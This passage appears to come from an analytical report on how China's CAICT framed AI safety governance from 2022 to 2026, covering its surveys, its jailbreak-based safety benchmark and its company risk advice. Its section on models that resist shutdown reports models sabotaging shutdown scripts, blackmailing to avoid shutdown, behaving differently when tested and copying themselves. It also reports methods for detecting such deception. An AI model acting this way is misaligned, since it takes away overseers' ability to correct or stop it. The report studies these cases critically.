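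The differences appear in what CAICT says AI safety should protect. The 2022 survey presents CAICT's safety framework as a way to secure AI systems that matter to national security, the economy and social stability. The survey names harm to human rights as a risk and reports that the G20 principles call for respect for human rights and democratic values, but CAICT's five qualities include neither. MERICS had found the same order of priorities in Chinese policy generally, with national security and stability ahead of privacy, transparency and individual rights.

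CAICT presents European, American and Chinese measures on facial recognition as parts of one worldwide move towards stricter regulation. It reports that the European Parliament had called for a ban on mass surveillance with biometric AI, and that some American states and cities had barred government agencies from using facial recognition in public places. For China, it cites the Personal Information Protection Law and a Supreme People's Court interpretation on face data. But the European and American measures were aimed largely at the state, while MERICS judged that China's data rules restricted companies and left the government almost free to collect data for policing. CAICT's Chinese example of abuse, the CCTV exposé, also concerns companies.

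MacroPolo is therefore right about the definition and the technical methods, and it claimed little else. It expected foreign influence to do little to stop the worst abuses of AI in China. A facial-recognition system could be accurate, treat groups fairly and protect stored data, and so do well on most of CAICT's five qualities, even if the police used it to track innocent people.

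## 2023 to 2026: large models and safety governance

CAICT has no known general survey for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but it published at least three companion papers on large models that year. It wrote one of them, November's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory that studies algorithm safety. The *Blue Paper* argues in its preface that regulators can't rely on a single approval before launch, because models change quickly, their decisions are hard to trace and their autonomous evolution is hard to control. It favors "agile governance", which combines binding law with softer rules and involves many parties. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated the paper under that title for his newsletter, ChinAI.

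Companies played a larger part in a December paper on the trustworthiness of large models. CAICT wrote it with the AI company SenseTime, which shares the copyright. The paper lists Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu among the main contributors. As with JD in 2021, companies that sell AI helped describe what makes it trustworthy.

CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) is about using large models in government. CAICT lists more than 50 models that Chinese provincial and local governments had deployed. CSET, which translated the paper, warned that many of these governments focus on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early, so the models could strengthen surveillance.

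### Ten pages in the 2024 survey

CAICT published its next general survey in December 2024 and now called it a blue book. One of its five chapters covers safety governance and fills about ten of the 57 pages (44 to 54). Trust and governance had filled about half of the 2022 survey, when trust was one of CAICT's three axes for AI. The share fell partly because the coverage of technology had grown much longer, to 24 pages on models, chips, software tools and data. About three pages of the safety chapter describe risks, and the rest covers how international bodies, governments, industry groups and companies had responded.

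CAICT divides AI risks into inherent and derived risks. Inherent risks are weaknesses in the AI system, including the servers and software it runs on. In CAICT's example, attackers used a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for AI programs, to attack thousands of servers and reportedly hijack computing power worth more than $1 billion. Derived risks are harms to people, society or humanity that follow when someone manages a system badly, misuses it or attacks it. CAICT's examples include Chinese fraud cases in which criminals used AI to imitate faces and voices, some involving as much as a million yuan.

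One event can involve both kinds of risk. If a model invents a medical fact, that is an inherent fault, and if a doctor relies on it and a patient is injured, the injury is a derived harm. But the fraud cases, like the malicious uses in CAICT's 2018 security paper, can happen without an inherent fault.

CAICT also lists derived risks to all of humanity. It warns that frontier models, the most capable ones, may in future cause uncontrollable extreme risks in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. This warning is graver than any in the 2022 survey, but it is one sentence long. CAICT doesn't explain how a model might help someone build or use a weapon of any of these kinds. It gives more detail about energy, reporting that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and produced 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

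The survey ends with four brief proposals on safety: better ways to identify risks, better ways to assess and prevent them, more tools for testing models, and more international cooperation. CAICT mostly does not specify who should do this work.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

The safety chapter also describes CAICT's own test, the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched with its industry alliance, AIIA, in April 2024. The benchmark has more than 500,000 test inputs on forbidden content, information leaks and social ethics. A model may refuse a plainly harmful request but comply when a user disguises it, so CAICT also used 16 attack methods and more than 80 attack templates. By August it had tested 25 Chinese and foreign models. CAICT says this gave it a first picture of their safety limits, but it publishes no scores in the survey.

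At first the benchmark covered more than offensive or illegal content. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it apparently also tested models' answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may indicate concern about humans losing control of AI. In a July 2024 paper on benchmarks, CAICT also prominently cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over. The tests are a weak measure of this danger, though, because a model that writes about wanting rights may only be imitating stories in its training data.

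In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, Ding writes that of three Chinese safety benchmarks he had checked, only CAICT's seemed to receive regular updates, but that the scope of those updates was shrinking. The May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

By January 2026, CAICT had expanded the benchmark to more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, with more than 30 partner organisations. A new version of the framework has five dimensions, including one called "frontier". This may partly answer Ding's criticism, but the only test results in CAICT's safety report from that month again concern hallucination.

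CAICT's newest general survey lists the 2025 priorities of the ministry's AI standards committee, which include a planned standard for testing the safety of large models. If the committee draws on CAICT's benchmark, CAICT's choice of what to test will influence what companies across the industry check.

### How much risk a company may accept

In December 2024 CAICT also published an AI Risk Governance Report of about 30 pages, aimed at companies. It argues that industry must do more because laws take a long time to write, AI products cross borders, and several companies often contribute to one system. The report advises companies to build their own safety teams and rules, then identify, assess and respond to risks.

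To assess a risk, a company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the level of risk it considers acceptable. If the risk is far above that level and the company can't reduce it soon, CAICT says it should consider delaying or cancelling deployment. If cheap measures would help, it should take them. It can accept and monitor low-priority risks, and insure against risks that could cause large financial losses but little social harm.

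This partly fills a gap in the 2022 survey, in which CAICT proposed a class of "ultra-high-risk" systems without saying whether anyone should hold them back. However, the company itself sets the acceptable level of risk. CAICT tells it to consider laws, industry standards and social ethics, but also says the level depends on the company's abilities and resources. A company with little money for safeguards could use this to justify taking more risk.

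CAICT adds that removing all risk is neither worth pursuing nor technically possible. That is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, which can give a few wrong answers without much damage. It is much less helpful for a model that could assist in making a biological weapon, because one failure might be a disaster and insurance would be of little use. CAICT cites international warnings about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, including the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, but its advice to companies contains no separate procedure for these dangers.

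### The framework of January 2026

CAICT's fullest statement on the subject is its AI Safety Governance Research Report, dated 2025 and issued in January 2026. The 44-page report presents a framework that CAICT calls "two horizontals and three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of AI. The table gives examples of CAICT's recommendations for each combination.

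| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set safety goals and limits on risk; assess likely effects at the start of a project | Clean the training data; train the model to answer safely; let experts attack it |
| Deployment | Test before launch; prefer local installation in sensitive fields such as finance and medicine | Repair software flaws; restrict access; filter harmful requests |
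| Use | Build risk controls into daily work; complete the required safety assessment and filing | Mark AI-generated content; check users' identities; watch for failures and emotional dependence |

The technical advice is more specific than in CAICT's earlier papers. For example, CAICT recommends making answers safer through direct preference optimisation, in which developers use pairs of safe and unsafe replies to train a model to favour the safe ones. For filtering, it describes three layers of protection. A list of forbidden words catches obvious requests, a language model screens for hidden bad intentions, and further controls limit what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may do.

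CAICT also measured hallucination and reports a serious problem in all the models it tested, with rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. Ding, who worked from a slide version of the report, found that all 15 models shown there had rates above 10 percent, but that the rates varied widely. The report doesn't describe the questions CAICT used. Deliberately difficult questions would produce more errors than ordinary use, so a hospital or bank can't use these figures to estimate how often a model will give its staff false information.

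CAICT recommends several of its own tools, citing its benchmark, its database of AI vulnerabilities and an industry standard it is leading as examples of good governance. Some may well be useful, but CAICT is again recommending a kind of work that it also provides.

### Models that resist shutdown

The report discusses models that resist human control. It cites experiments in which OpenAI models bypassed or sabotaged a shutdown script, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and research on models that behaved more safely in tests than in real use. CAICT attributes such problems to growing capability, which is almost the opposite of its claim in 2018 that the real danger came from AI that was too weak.

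CAICT handles this evidence rather loosely. It writes that the OpenAI models evaded shutdown in a large number of tests, but the only figure it gives is 7 refusals in 100 tests of the model o3. It cites an article in the trade magazine *Campus Technology* for the blackmail case rather than Anthropic's own account. The shutdown and blackmail cases also come from staged tests, which are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it in ordinary use.

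CAICT recommends several ways to look for deception by models. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't behave well only when tested. They can also disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task, or monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The organisations CAICT names in connection with these methods are all foreign, and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research. For more familiar work, such as cleaning data and finding software flaws, it also names Chinese universities and companies.

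CAICT's general survey, issued the same month, has a safety chapter of about nine pages out of 67. The chapter divides risks into "real" and "frontier" ones. Its examples of real risks include attacks on AI agents and a case in which American lawyers submitted court documents citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The frontier risks are resistance to shutdown, deception and self-replication, in which a model makes a working copy of itself. CAICT reports that researchers at Fudan University tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves.

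CAICT names two models as having shown self-replication, one of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The longer safety report, for which CAICT thanks Alibaba, doesn't mention self-replication, so all the models it names in its frontier cases are American. The omission doesn't prove that Alibaba influenced the text, since CAICT may have used different writers.

### Risks that hold back industry

CAICT opens the safety report by saying that attention around the world has moved from large-scale risks to the risks that hold back industry, and that governance now puts more weight on releasing the technology's value. This claim fits poorly with the shutdown experiments, but the report contains some evidence for it. France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit instead of a safety summit, and that month Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. However, CAICT also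 reports that Hinton and other leading scientists signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025 calling for red lines on AI behaviour, so the claim describes some governments better than it describes the scientists.

In its outlook for the short and medium term, CAICT wants better labelling of AI-generated content, more explainable decisions, better company management and safety tests for particular industries. It leaves AI that surpasses humans, and might not share their core interests, to the distant future, although models that resisted shutdown already existed in 2025. CAICT admits that its understanding of AI safety is limited, and it could defend this order on the grounds that companies know how to label a video but nobody knows how to guarantee control over a superhuman system. But that would be a reason to start the research early, and CAICT's only proposal for that is a brief call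 for work on "safety by design".

The emphasis on industry closely follows government policy. CAICT begins the preface with the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and society. CAICT calls this development a "flywheel" that needs a "safety core". According to CAICT, the State Council also asks in the opinion for stronger safety capabilities and flexible governance shared among many parties, which is similar to what CAICT offers in its framework.

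The ministry's priorities were similar. MIIT and three other ministries had issued a national guide to AI standards in June 2024. It placed safety and governance last of seven parts, with the stated purpose of protecting the industry's development. The safety part covers subjects such as data, algorithms, content labels and ethics, but not loss of control, so CAICT went further than the guide when it wrote about models that resist shutdown. The subject wasn't off limits, though. A national standards committee had discussed loss of control in its AI safety framework of September 2024, ten months after CAICT's paper on large models did.

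Ding notes that the report's four authors were affiliated with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. In the preface, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Postal Savings Bank of China, China Mobile, China Unicom, a medical data company and a coal research institute, as well as several universities and legal scholars.

Many of these companies appear later as good examples. CAICT praises China Mobile's internal safety guidelines and says that Postal Savings Bank greatly reduced the risk of improper chatbot answers, but gives no figure. The companies it names in connection with harm to the public are mostly American. They include OpenAI, which a couple sued over their son's suicide, and Workday, which faces a lawsuit over age discrimination by its hiring software. The report includes little about what went wrong at the Chinese companies that helped with it.

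### Commitments without verification

CAICT and AIIA published their AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by January 2026. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, such as how they organise their safety teams, attack their own models and respond to emergencies.

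These disclosures are more useful than a signature alone, because customers and researchers can compare what companies say they do. But the companies are describing their own work, and CAICT doesn't report that anyone checked their descriptions. It says sandboxes (controlled trials) and cooperation with third parties could in future ensure that the disclosures are true and the measures work. CAICT doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke its commitments. At least four signatories had no disclosure in the July round, although some may have joined later.

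According to CAICT's risk report, the 16 companies that signed international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment if the risks became too great. CAICT mentions no such promise in its summary of the Chinese pledge.

### After January 2026

China Daily (2026) reported in August that, by CAICT's estimate, China's AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and the country had more than 6,600 AI companies by June 2026. These growth figures don't show whether CAICT's view of safety had changed since January.
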